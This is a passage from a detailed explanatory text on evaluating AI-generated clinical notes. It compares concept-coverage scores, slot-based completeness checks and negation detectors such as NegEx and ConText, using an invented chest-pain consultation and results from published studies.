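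MEDCON can even give worse notes a higher score. In another test, GPT-5.2 wrote notes from only the list of concepts and relationships, without the transcript. Compared with notes written from the transcript, these contained fewer of the reference's claims (76.65%) and more than four times as many unsupported ones (2.56%), yet their average MEDCON score was slightly higher (60.3 versus 59.8). A likely reason is that Henry and Gong's software had already converted the concepts to standard UMLS names. If a model copies those names into its note, a string matcher can find them more easily.

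The prompt also affects MEDCON recall. On ACI-Bench, Hossain and colleagues measured a recall of 60.4% for Qwen3-235B with their own prompt and 68.1% with a prompt that included two complete ACI-Bench consultations and their notes. The much smaller Qwen2.5-72B went from 58.4% to 66.2%, so the choice of prompt made a bigger difference than the choice between these two models. On the rehabilitation sessions, however, Qwen3-235B's recall fell from 45.7% to 34.9% with the example prompt. A high benchmark score may partly reflect how well the model has copied that benchmark's style.

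GPT-5 Pro had the highest recall on the rehabilitation sessions, at 48.6%. Precision averaged 12.7% across the four models tested, so only about one in eight concepts in the drafts also appeared in the therapist's note. Precision was low largely because the therapists wrote very short notes, so Hossain and colleagues treated recall as their main result and also scored individual claims.

Other researchers no longer count concepts. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) compares notes by GPT-5.4 and two other models. It uses two model judges and seven automatic scores, all based on similar wording or similar meaning. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes ACI-Bench in a collection of 30 medical tests and uses language models to grade the open-ended ones. Both a medical dictionary and a language model can match synonyms, but a language model can also consider the rest of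 the sentence.

Developers have also used concept coverage to improve notes. In *Medically Aware GPT-3 as a Data Generator for Medical Dialogue Summarization*, Chintagunta, Katariya and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write several summaries of the same exchange and kept the one that contained the most concepts from the conversation. This method needs no reference note, so it could in principle run on every consultation. But it favors summaries that mention more concepts, even if what they say about those concepts is wrong.

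Hossain and colleagues use a similar comparison to find omissions in a finished draft. A language model lists the concepts in the transcript and then in the draft. The software marks a transcript concept as missing if its name doesn't appear in the draft and none of the draft's concepts is close enough in meaning. It measures closeness with SapBERT, a model that turns medical terms into lists of numbers so that similar terms have similar numbers. A similarity of at least 0.80 counts as a match, so the draft doesn't have to use the dictionary's wording.

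The resulting list of missing concepts can prompt a correction, but an empty list doesn't mean the note is complete. In the rehabilitation sessions, the lists made from the transcripts contained only 8 to 15% of the 648 concepts in the therapists' notes. Some of the rest were observations that nobody said aloud, and others were mentioned but the model missed them.

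## Checking completeness slot by slot

Concept coverage depends on what the reference note happens to mention. An alternative is to decide before the consultation what every note must contain. Each item is a slot, meaning a named field that should hold a value, such as drug allergy or duration of symptoms. The check has three steps:

1. Fix the list of slots.
2. Extract the value of each slot from the conversation, by hand or with software.
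3. Test whether the note contains the same value.

One list of slots works for every patient with a similar problem, whereas a consultation checklist has to be written for each recording. But the slot list can only include what its writers expected to come up.

### A formula from hotel and taxi bookings

*Abstractive Dialog Summarization with Semantic Scaffolds* (Yuan and Yu, 2019) turns this idea into a score called Critical Information Completeness (CIC). The paper uses MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 conversations in which a tourist asks a clerk to book hotels, restaurants, taxis and so on.

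Their objection to ROUGE was that it gives every word the same weight. Suppose the reference is "You are going to [restaurant name] at [time]" and the summary stops after "at". Six of the seven items match, so ROUGE-1 is 92%, but the tourist doesn't know when to turn up. CIC counts only the slot values:

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{\sum_{v \in V} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(v)}{m}$$

$V$ is the set of slot values in the reference summary, $m$ is the number of values in it, and $\text{Count}_{\text{match}}(v)$ is 1 if value $v$ also appears in the summary being scored and 0 otherwise. The restaurant summary has one of the two values, so its CIC is 50%.

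Bookings suit this score because the slots are few and known in advance, and a value such as "18:45" means much the same wherever it appears. Yuan and Yu also used the slots to write better summaries. Their software replaced each value with the name of its slot, wrote a sentence around the name, and copied the value back in. This raised CIC from 53.1 to 70.3. Their best system reached 70.5, so it still lost about three in ten values.

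CIC measures recall, so false additions don't lower it. In one conversation, the client wanted a guesthouse with free wifi. An older summariser included the wifi but then added that the hotel didn't need to have internet, and this contradiction didn't lower its score.

### Why a symptom needs a status

Yuan and Yu mention doctor-patient conversations as a possible use for automatic summaries. But a symptom's name is much less informative than a restaurant's. Patients deny many of the symptoms doctors ask about, so a medical slot also needs a status, such as present or absent.

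*Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes software trained at Google to do this. Eighteen professional medical scribes labelled 2,950 transcripts of primary care visits, using a list of 186 symptoms. They marked each symptom as "experienced", "not experienced" or "other". "Other" covered both symptoms whose status was unclear and symptoms that didn't belong in the note, so the invented patient's possible fever would have had the same label as an irrelevant symptom.

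The status often depends on several turns of the conversation. In one example, the doctor asks about the patient's bladder, and the patient says they have to go "all the time". The doctor asks whether this happens at night, and the patient says no, only during the day. The correct labels are "experienced" for frequent urination and "not experienced" for nocturia (getting up at night to urinate), though neither symptom is named in the conversation.

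Three scribes labelled each test conversation, and the researchers combined their labels by voting. The table gives the F1 scores against the combined labels, with each symptom counted once per conversation.

| Who or what extracted the symptoms | Name only | Name and status |
|---|---|---|
| One scribe | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Model that first finds the relevant words, then labels them | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Model that reads five turns at a time and writes a list | 0.70 | 0.55 |

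Adding the status lowered the scribes' score by 0.06 and the models' scores by 0.13 and 0.15. The models therefore had particular trouble working out whether the patient had the symptom. With transcripts from a speech recogniser, the better model's score for name and status fell further, from 0.58 to 0.52. Across all tests and scoring methods, F1 ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

The human score is a little too high because each scribe's labels also counted towards the vote. The scribes didn't agree with one another very well, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.4. Some of the disagreement was harmless. Pain during exercise could count as either muscle pain or general pain, and scribes often highlighted different words for the same symptom. When a model got credit for matching any of the three scribes, its score for name and status rose from 0.58 to 0.69, so some of its apparent mistakes were acceptable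 alternatives.

### The Medical Scribe corpus

*The Medical Scribe* (Shafran, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes later work in which much of the same team labelled about 6,000 visits. The team first tried to label everything needed to fill the slots of a complete note. The scribes found this extremely hard and slow, and their labels still disagreed. The team then split the work into separate tasks for symptoms, medications and conditions, and had the scribes go through each conversation several times.

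| Task | F1 for name only | F1 for name and status |
|---|---|---|
| Medications | 0.90 | Not scored |
| Symptoms | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Conditions | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The medication score measures only whether the model found each mention of a drug. The scribes used the same label for past drugs, current drugs and future prescriptions. In one of the paper's examples, a patient says that only their brother needs insulin shots, and the correct label for "insulin" is the same as for the patient's own tablets. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still write "Takes ramipril" for the invented patient.

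The low scores for symptoms and conditions somewhat overstate the problem. Medically trained reviewers examined the models' apparent errors and found that the model was right in 19 to 38% of cases, depending on the task. They also found that 17 to 32% of the errors wouldn't have affected the note.

### Extraction with newer language models

The Google models were small networks trained for one task, so their scores are now only of historical interest. Current language models can attempt the same task from written instructions.

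In *BRIDGE* (2025), Wu, Gu and colleagues tested 95 language models on 87 clinical tasks in nine languages. One task, IMCS-V2-SR, closely resembles Du and colleagues' task. The model reads a Chinese online consultation about a sick child, lists the symptoms under standard names, and marks each as positive, negative or uncertain. The status has to fit the whole conversation, so a model that ignores a later correction gets it wrong. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022) describes the collection of 4,116 consultations that the task draws on.

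BRIDGE groups this task with others under "event extraction", where a model must find an item and its details or relationships. When models were given no worked examples, the best average for the group was 31.8 out of 100, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That average also covers tasks such as linking treatments to medical problems in hospital discharge summaries, so it is not a score for symptoms in conversations alone.

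The average also understates what the models can do. Extraction scores rose substantially when the prompt included five worked examples, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the examples clarifying the definitions. A model may correctly identify that a child has no fever and still score lower for using a different name or category from the annotators. The newest models tested date from September 2025, so a hospital that wants to rely on slot extraction today should test its own model on its own consultations.

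Some developers restrict what the model can write. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.2 or Llama 4 Scout reads a transcript and returns only a code for each field and its value. Ordinary software then adds the field's name and checks the value against the schema, the list of fields and the values they accept. This prevents the model from inventing fields but not from reversing a symptom, because the schema accepts both "present" and "absent" for arm pain.

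### Ten slots for the invented consultation

A template for chest symptoms might contain these ten slots:

| Slot | Value in the consultation | Value in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | Chest tightness | Chest tightness | Right |
| Duration | Three days | Three days | Right |
| Trigger | Climbing stairs | Exertion | Right |
| Breathlessness | Present | Present | Right |
| Arm pain | Absent | Present | Wrong |
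| Cough | Absent | Absent | Right |
| Fever | Possible, on Sunday | Blank | Missing |
| Drug allergy | Penicillin | Blank | Missing |
| Medication | Ramipril, stopped two weeks ago | Ramipril, current | Wrong |
| Family history | Father, heart attack at 50 | Father, heart attack at 50 | Right |

The draft fills eight of the ten slots (80%) and gets six right, which is 60% of all slots and 75% of those filled. An exact text match would reject "exertion" and leave five correct.

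The same draft got four of eight facts right (50%) when the reference was a list of facts. It scores higher here because the chest tightness, its duration and its trigger count as three items instead of one.

A check for filled fields misses the errors about arm pain and ramipril because it tests only whether each slot has a value. To catch them, the check has to compare the note's values with values extracted from the conversation, and both must include a status, "absent" for the arm pain and "stopped" for the ramipril. The extraction can introduce new mistakes. If the same model misreads the patient's "No" both when it writes the note and when it fills the slots, the two values match and the check passes. If a different model fills the slots, it might not repeat the mistake.

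A missing allergy is the easiest omission to catch with this method. If every note must have an allergy status, simple software can flag a blank in any consultation's note, even if the doctor forgot to ask, without needing a reference note or a transcript. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether the allergy belonged in the note. The doctor only has to look for the patient's answer in the transcript and, if it isn't there, ask the patient.

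### General and specialty templates

The possible fever is also easy to catch, but only because this template has a slot for it. A general template for all consultations would probably include allergies, medication and follow-up, but not fever or arm pain. A template for chest symptoms includes both, but would be a poor fit for a patient with an ingrown toenail. A person or a program has to choose the right template for each patient, and the reason for the visit may change during the consultation.

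Longer templates catch more omissions but also leave more blanks. *LLM StructCore* (2026) describes a system that fills in a 134-item form about breathlessness from written clinical notes. Most items are unknown for any given patient, even though the form covers a single symptom. If a consultation provided values for 30 items, a check that flags every blank would produce 104 warnings, and a doctor would soon stop reading them.

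Flowsheets, the tables in which hospital nurses record observations, pose a similar problem. They can have hundreds of rows, according to *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025). Software that turns a nurse's dictation into entries has to find the few rows that apply.

One compromise is to require only a few slots in every note, such as allergies and current medication, and to make the rest depend on the main complaint. For the optional slots, the software would warn the doctor only if the conversation contains a value that the note lacks. It would still warn a doctor who never asked about allergies, but not one who never asked about a cough.

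### When a required field becomes "none"

Software can also fill a blank with a default, such as "No known drug allergies". The default will often be right, since many patients have no drug allergies, but it replaces a visible gap with what looks like the patient's answer.

A language model may also fill an empty field with "none" when no default is set. If its instructions require a value for drug allergy and the conversation doesn't contain one, "none" is a likely continuation because it appears in so many notes. It is also an acceptable value, so it passes a schema check. Required fields could explain some of the invented denials that Fox and colleagues found, but the researchers didn't test this.

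Suppose the scribe fills the two blanks in the invented draft with "No fever" and "No known drug allergies":

| Version of the draft | Slots filled | Slots right | Share of filled slots that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% |
| With the two blanks filled | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The new note is more dangerous, because a doctor who reads it has less reason to ask about allergies before prescribing amoxicillin. But its completeness has risen to 100%, and a recall score such as CIC hasn't changed. Only the last column shows that the note got worse. Anyone who uses slots to judge a scribe therefore needs to report both how many slots are filled and how many of the filled values are right.

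A template can reduce the temptation by accepting "unknown" as an answer. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from spoken conversations between patients and an AI agent. Field $k$ has a value $y_k$, which must satisfy

$$y_k \in \{\tau_k, \bot\}$$

where $\tau_k$ stands for the kind of value that the field accepts, such as a phone number, and $\bot$ means that the field is not filled. The system needs this option because the agent may skip a question.

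Each slot in a clinical note needs more options than "filled" and "not filled". For arm pain, the options could be "present", "absent", "uncertain" and "not asked". A later reader can then tell whether the patient denied arm pain or was never asked about it, and a possible fever doesn't have to be recorded as a definite one.

The competition behind *LLM StructCore* penalised both empty values and values that the source text didn't support, so a system couldn't do well by guessing everywhere. In *LLM StructCore*, a language model condenses the clinical note under nine fixed headings. A conventional program then fills in the form and removes positive findings that lack evidence. A similar filter for consultations could reject "No known drug allergies" unless the transcript contained a question about allergies and the patient's answer.

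The software can also ask the doctor. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined facts missing from AI drafts of notes on 3,000 real primary care visits in the US. A language model assigned a cause to each missing fact, using categories that clinical experts had helped to refine. By this count, a short question to the clinician could resolve nearly half of the gaps, including examination findings that nobody said aloud and things the doctor took for granted. The estimate doesn't account for how often busy doctors would reply or answer correctly. Still, a question such as "Did you ask about allergies?" lets someone who was at the visit decide what the note should say.

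### What a list of slots can't anticipate

Suppose the invented patient had mentioned on the way out that their partner had been getting headaches since somebody repaired the boiler. This could point to carbon monoxide poisoning, which can also cause breathlessness and chest pain. None of the ten slots covers boilers or the partner's health, so a note could leave out the remark and still score 100%.

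Visits that cover several problems also cause trouble, because a value may belong to more than one of them. The invented consultation contains two periods: three days of chest tightness and two weeks without ramipril. If the template has a single field for duration, software could put "two weeks" in it. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues had their scribes link each symptom or drug to its details, but to keep the work manageable they left out some relationships, including the order in which symptoms began and whether a drug relieved them. They point out that chest pain followed by breathlessness can have different implications from the reverse order.

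Longer preparation doesn't completely solve this. The scribes kept meeting situations the guidelines hadn't covered, and the team had to change the labels and pay to have some conversations relabelled. A hospital that introduces a template should expect to revise it too.

Patients' own concerns are especially hard to turn into slots. The invented patient might be afraid of having a heart attack like their father, or might refuse to go to hospital because they care for someone at home. Either could affect the plan. A template can include a free-text field for concerns, but a check for filled fields would accept "Patient is worried" even though it leaves out the reason. A field called "Other" is often correctly left empty, so a blank there doesn't show that something is missing.

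## Checking which findings are marked absent

A slot for arm pain and a concept from the medical dictionary each need a status, such as present or absent, as well as a name. In written notes, a small program called a negation detector can often supply the status. Other software first marks the medical terms in a sentence, and the detector then identifies which ones the sentence negates.

A reviewer can run the detector on both the draft and the reference note and compare the results. With the invented notes, the comparison would show "No arm pain" in the reference and "arm pain" in the draft, a difference that concept coverage misses.

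### How NegEx works

The best-known detector is NegEx, from Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. It handles one sentence at a time:

1. Matching software marks the findings and diseases that have UMLS names, so "chest pain" becomes a single item. It also removes the punctuation.
2. NegEx sets aside false triggers, which contain a negative word but don't deny a finding. "Gram-negative", for example, describes a type of bacteria.
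3. It looks for a negation phrase such as "no", "denies" or "without". If a marked term follows with at most five items in between (single words or marked terms), NegEx labels that term absent.
4. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", work backwards and negate a term that comes before them, with the same limit of five items.

Anything that NegEx doesn't label absent counts as not absent.

One of the paper's examples is "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema". Cyanosis is a blue tinge to the skin, clubbing is a swelling of the fingertips, and edema is a build-up of fluid. The matching software marked only cyanosis and edema. NegEx correctly labels both absent, because "no" comes directly before "cyanosis" and is separated from "edema" by three items ("cyanosis", "clubbing" and "or"). Clubbing gets no label because the software didn't mark it.

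In "No chest pain but reports breathlessness", the original rule correctly labels chest pain absent. It also wrongly labels breathlessness absent, because only "chest pain", "but" and "reports" stand between "no" and "breathlessness". Chapman and colleagues found the same fault in their test sentences, one of which contained "no cyanosis and positive edema".

Long lists cause the opposite mistake. In "No chest pain, cough, fever, nausea, vomiting, rash or headache", NegEx labels the rash absent because only five items separate it from "no", but it doesn't label the headache absent because seven do, counting "or". A wider limit would fix this list but would produce more errors like the one about breathlessness.

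### The original test

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients in Pittsburgh. The sentences mentioned 1,235 findings and diseases, and three physicians judged whether each was present, absent or unclear. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Physicians: absent | Physicians: present or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| NegEx: absent | 267 | 49 |
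| NegEx: not absent | 76 | 843 |

The paper reports three figures:

- **Sensitivity**, which is the same as recall, was 77.8% (267 of the 343 absent findings).
- **Specificity**, the share of the other findings that NegEx correctly left alone, was 94.5% (843 of 892).
- **Positive predictive value**, which is the same as precision, was 84.5% (267 of the 316 findings that NegEx labelled absent).

An older rule at the same university marked every finding between a negation phrase and the end of the sentence as absent. It identified more of the absent findings (88.3%), but its precision was only 68.4%.

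A few phrases caused many of the false negations. The researchers had included "versus" as a negation phrase, and it was wrong all 16 times. "Pneumonia versus bronchitis" means that the doctor is undecided. Without "versus", precision would have been 89%. "Not" was right only 58% of the time. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have nearly the same grammar, but only the first means that the patient has no infection.

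The same team reported a much higher precision, 97%, for a similar rule with a longer list of phrases in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001). They ran the rule on 42,160 reports and had physicians check 813 of the negations. The standard was easier, though, because the physicians also counted findings from the patient's past as absent. In the first test, "no history of previous" stroke had counted as an error.

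Such a simple rule works because doctors use a small number of phrases for most negations. In the larger set of reports, seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations, and "no" alone accounted for 51%. Doctors also often record that a finding is absent. The rule labelled between 39% and 83% of all observations absent, depending on the type of report.

### Stopping words, time and other people

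*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx. In ConText, a negation phrase applies through the end of the sentence unless a stopping word such as "but", "however" or "although" comes first. In "No chest pain but reports breathlessness", the negation ends at "but", so ConText correctly marks breathlessness as present. Later versions of NegEx also use stopping words.

ConText applies the same method to two other questions, each with its own word lists:

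- **When?** A condition can be recent, historical (it began at least 14 days before the visit) or hypothetical, as in "return if she develops fever".
- **Whose?** In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the word "mother" assigns the heart failure (CHF) to someone else. The word "patient" then ends that assignment, so the chest pain belongs to the patient.

In the invented notes, ConText would assign the heart attack to someone other than the patient because of the word "father". A comparison with the reference note could therefore catch a draft that recorded the heart attack as the patient's own.

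Chapman, Chu and Dowling tested ConText on 90 emergency department reports that mentioned 1,620 conditions, 773 of them negated. Recall and precision for negation were both 97%, but recall for historical conditions was 67%. Only eight conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText identified four of them.

ConText's 97% may be higher than the original NegEx's score partly because the tests differed. ConText had to handle only 55 conditions, most of them relevant to chest infections, and other software had already dealt with words such as "afebrile" (without fever). The reports also came from a different department. The researchers didn't run the two methods on the same text, so we don't know how much the stopping words contributed.

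### Why high scores did not carry over between hospitals

By 2014, several teams had published scores above 90%, and many researchers considered negation detection solved. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested that belief on four collections of medical text. They compared a version of the NegEx rules with a classifier trained on examples that people had labelled. The table gives F1 scores for identifying negated terms.

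| Test collection | NegEx rules | Classifier trained on i2b2 | Classifier trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx test set (six types of report from Pittsburgh) | 95.3 | 95.4 | Not tested |
| i2b2 (mostly discharge summaries) | 82.1 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| MiPACQ (encyclopedia articles, doctors' questions and clinical notes) | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| SHARP (radiology and breast cancer notes) | 62.3 | 74.7 | 93.5 |

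The rules did best on text from the medical centre where their developers worked. That test set is also easier because people selected its sentences by hand and marked only one phrase in each.

A trained classifier has the same problem. On the SHARP notes, it scored 93.5 after training on other SHARP notes, but only 74.7 after training on i2b2. Adding more data from a different collection didn't reliably help. A classifier trained on a fifth of the i2b2 training data did about as well on the other collections as one trained on all of it.

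Wu and colleagues found no single cause for the differences. Some come from the labels. The i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" as a negated finding, while the others required a separate negative word. The items marked in i2b2 are also all medical problems, while those in SHARP include body parts, drugs and procedures.

The share of terms that are negated may also explain part of the gap. Only 4.2% of the marked terms in the SHARP test were negated, compared with 20.7% in the NegEx test set. Suppose a detector finds 95% of absent findings and wrongly negates 2% of the others. With 200 absent findings in 1,000, it gets 190 right and makes 16 false negations, for an F1 of 0.94. With only 40, it gets 38 right and makes about 19 false negations, so its F1 falls to 0.78 even though its error rates are the same.

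Writing style also affects how well negation is detected. In *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023) found that their ConText-style rules had an F1 of 0.906 on discharge letters but only 0.732 on GPs' short, informal entries. RobBERT, a trained language model, dropped much less, from 0.963 to 0.931. The rules missed 51 negations because Dutch doctors often put a minus sign after a symptom to show that it is absent. Adding the minus sign to the rules would catch these, but the rules would then also treat the hyphen in "infection-induced disease" as negating "infection".

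A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a particular hospital's notes. The hospital needs to label a sample of its own notes and test the detector on those. If an AI scribe writes the notes, the hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or template, since either can change the wording.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

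Old rules are still in use. A July 2026 review, *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, describes NegEx as a common choice in rule-based systems. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), researchers use rules of this kind to produce the reference labels for training and scoring other software, so any mistakes in the rules end up in those labels.

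In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) compared several approaches on the i2b2 collection. The table gives each approach's scores for recognising absent and possible findings.

| Detector | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further for this task | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| Classifier based on BioBERT | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| NegEx | 0.897 | Not scored |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 0.891 | 0.692 |
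| Amazon's medical text service | 0.788 | 0.659 |
| Microsoft's medical text service | 0.761 | 0.583 |

All the researchers worked for John Snow Labs, which develops this kind of software, and the top two rows show their own models. Those models had trained on other i2b2 documents, which gave them the advantage that Wu and colleagues described. GPT-4o read altered text because the dataset's terms forbid sending the original to an outside service. The researchers scored the Amazon and Microsoft services only on terms those services had found themselves. The table is good evidence that training on similar notes helps, but not that the commercial services would do this badly elsewhere.

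Newer general models do much better, at least on radiology reports. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, used 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The software had to classify each mention of 12 urgent findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, as ruled out by the report or not. The general models received instructions and ten worked examples. The trained classifiers learned from 4,200 reports that a doctor had labelled. The researchers tested all the models and classifiers on 1,200 other reports.

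| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Three trained classifiers, best version of each | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 |

The gap between GPT-5.3 Chat and the trained classifiers is small, and a hospital may find ten examples easier to produce than 4,200 labelled reports. But the classifiers are cheaper to run. GPT-5.3 Chat cost $21.80 for the 1,200 test reports, while one of the classifiers cost about a cent.

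The researchers refined their instructions using GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have given it an advantage over the other two general models. Gemma 4 recognised only 81.5% of abbreviated negations such as "(–) Metastasis", compared with 97.2% for GPT-5.3 Chat. The classifiers had the benefit of training on the same hospital's reports.

Smaller comparisons had similar results. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports that, in German emergency medicine, a classifier with task-specific training recognised negation better than two models without such training. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, a language model checking for negation missed fewer disease complications than a rule-based check.

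Some models do much worse when the task changes. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about findings that were absent from chest X-rays. It often chose a negated option that contradicted the correct answer, and its accuracy was 2.17% on one set and 16.16% on another. These questions involve images and an older model, so the figures don't apply to notes. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested small models on general text. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B's F1 for spotting unsupported content fell from 82.8 to 28.2 when the text contained negations. A good score for labelling "no fracture" therefore doesn't mean the same model can judge negated statements in another task.

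### Negation F1

A detector labels one text, and a score is needed to compare two. Joshi and colleagues used negation F1, which covers only the concepts that the draft contains. Let $D$ be the set of concepts in the draft, $N_{\text{draft}}$ the concepts that the draft marks absent, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the concepts that the reference note marks absent. Their definition can then be written as:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N_{\text{draft}} \cap N_{\text{ref}}|}{|N_{\text{draft}}|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_{\text{draft}} \cap N_{\text{ref}}|}{|N_{\text{ref}} \cap D|}$$

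The two invented notes share six concepts. The reference marks two of them absent, arm pain and cough, and the draft marks only the cough absent. Precision is 1 out of 1, or 1.00, and recall is 1 out of 2, or 0.50. Negation F1 is therefore:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.00 \times 0.50}{1.00 + 0.50} = 0.67$$

Unlike concept F1, this score changes when the draft falsely reports arm pain. But if the draft leaves out a denied symptom, that symptom is no longer in $D$, so it drops out of the calculation. The table shows how both scores change when only the denied symptoms differ.

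| Version of the draft | Concept F1 | Negation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with "arm pain" | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Correct, with "no arm pain" | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Arm pain left out | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Arm pain and cough both left out | 0.67 | Undefined |

A draft that omits the pertinent negative gets the same perfect negation score as one that records it. Concept F1 falls, but no more than it would for any other missing concept. The last version contains no denials, so its precision would be zero divided by zero.

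The score also doesn't reflect which kind of reversal is more dangerous. Suppose a draft correctly records "no arm pain" and "no cough" but changes the patient's breathlessness to "no breathlessness". Two of its three denials are right, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.80. This F1 is higher than the original draft's 0.67, although hiding a real symptom is usually worse than adding a false one.

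The detector's mistakes also affect the result. If the draft had contained "No cough but reports breathlessness and arm pain", the original NegEx rule would have labelled all three symptoms absent, because exactly five items separate "no" from "arm pain". The arm pain, which the draft wrongly reported, would then count as a correct denial, and the breathlessness, which it correctly reported, would count as an error. A version with stopping words avoids this mistake.

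A more informative check lists whether the draft keeps, reverses or omits each denial in the reference note. The original draft keeps one and reverses one. Counting denials that appear only in the draft would also catch invented ones, such as "No known drug allergies" when nobody asked about allergies.

### When the answer is in the next speaker's turn

The transcript is better evidence than a reference note of what the patient said, but it is harder to check with a negation detector. NegEx assumes that a finding and its denial are in the same sentence, as they usually are in dictated summaries. In conversation, the denial often comes in a separate sentence.

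In the invented consultation, the finding is in the question, "Any pain down your arm?", and the negation phrase is in the answer, "No". NegEx therefore won't label arm pain absent, even if the matching software recognises "pain down your arm" as arm pain. A check that compares the transcript with the draft would then find arm pain in both and pass the draft's false statement. If the doctor asked about the cough in the same way, the check would also flag the draft's correct "No cough" as an error.

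One repair is to attach a bare "no" to the finding in the previous question. It would work for the arm pain, as long as the speaker labels are right, but many exchanges don't follow this pattern:

- **Permission.** If the doctor asks, "Do you mind if we talk about your chest pain?", then "No" means that the patient agrees to talk about it. The chest pain is still there.
- **Negative questions.** After "So you haven't had a fever?", "No" normally confirms that there was none. A rule that treats two negatives as a positive would record a fever. "Yes" could mean either "Yes, that's right" or "Yes, I have."
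- **Double negatives.** "It's not that I never get breathless" means that the patient sometimes does.
- **Weak denials.** "Not really" may mean no cough, or a cough that the patient considers too mild to mention.
- **Corrections.** A patient may say "No" and then add, "Well, a bit on Tuesday."
- **Several findings at once.** After "Any cough, fever or chest pain?", a quick "No" may answer only the last part.

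Two exchanges in Joshi and colleagues' data show how much the wording matters. A doctor asked whether a patient's back hurt, and the patient typed "nope my back feels fine". "Nope" isn't on the original NegEx list, and the rest of the answer contains no negative word. Another doctor asked whether this was the first time the patient's period had been so late. The patient's "no" confirmed an earlier problem, and they explained that their period had been two weeks late before and that they had missed it twice.

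The answer may also be missing from the transcript. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"*, studied the sounds that people use instead of "yes" and "no". Two people re-enacted 36 real primary care visits in a sound studio, and the researchers ran the recordings through medical speech recognisers from Google and Amazon. In these visits, 76 of the sounds carried clinical information, such as an "uh-uh" in answer to a question about previous surgery. Google's software got 94.7% of them wrong and Amazon's got 98.7% wrong, although both had overall word error rates of 12 to 13%.

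The software usually deleted these sounds or replaced them with something meaningless. It never turned a "yes" sound into a "no" sound or the reverse. The transcript therefore contains an unanswered question, but a summariser may guess the answer. Only six of the 76 sounds were "uh-uh", so the test provides little evidence about denials. It also dates from November 2021, and newer recognisers may do better.

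A language model can read the question and the answer together, so it should handle many of these cases better than a rule. The high scores from 2025 and 2026 come from written records, so they don't show this. Fox and colleagues' audit found that commercial scribes still reverse some findings. A hospital could test a model by collecting exchanges like those above from its own consultations, having clinicians label the answers, and counting how many the model gets right.

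### Uncertain findings and stopped drugs

A detector that can only label findings as present or absent mislabels those that are past or uncertain. For example, the invented patient used to take ramipril and may have had a fever.

| Statement | Correct status | NegEx label |
|---|---|---|
| "No arm pain" | Absent | Absent |
| "Possible fever on Sunday" | Uncertain | Not absent |
| "Stopped ramipril two weeks ago" | Past | Not absent, if the software marks drugs |
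| "Father had a heart attack at 50" | Someone else's | Not absent |

A draft that turned the possible fever into a definite one would therefore pass a negation check. If the reference note had instead read "No arm pain or cough, possible fever", the original rule would have labelled the fever absent, because only four items separate it from "no".

Uncertainty is harder to recognise than absence. In the comparison by Kocaman and colleagues, the best score for possible findings was 0.787, compared with 0.975 for absent ones. People find it difficult too. When van Es and colleagues sorted their detectors' errors into types, they disagreed most often about which ones involved speculation. One example was the phrase "no eczema after all?", which could be a denial or a doctor thinking aloud.

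Adding "stopped" to the list of negation phrases to solve the ramipril problem would make the rule label chest pain absent in "Stopped work because of chest pain". Even where the rule worked, "no ramipril" would omit that the patient took the drug until two weeks ago. A useful record needs the drug, the change and the date. For example, one of Joshi and colleagues' patients had taken propranolol for migraines and "stopped taking it on tuesday".

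More labels can separate these cases. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) uses seven: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history and historical. Stinard is concerned that software may detect the right status but lose it when another program searches the record. For example, a search for "chest pain" can return a note in which the patient denied it, and a model may answer as if the patient had it.

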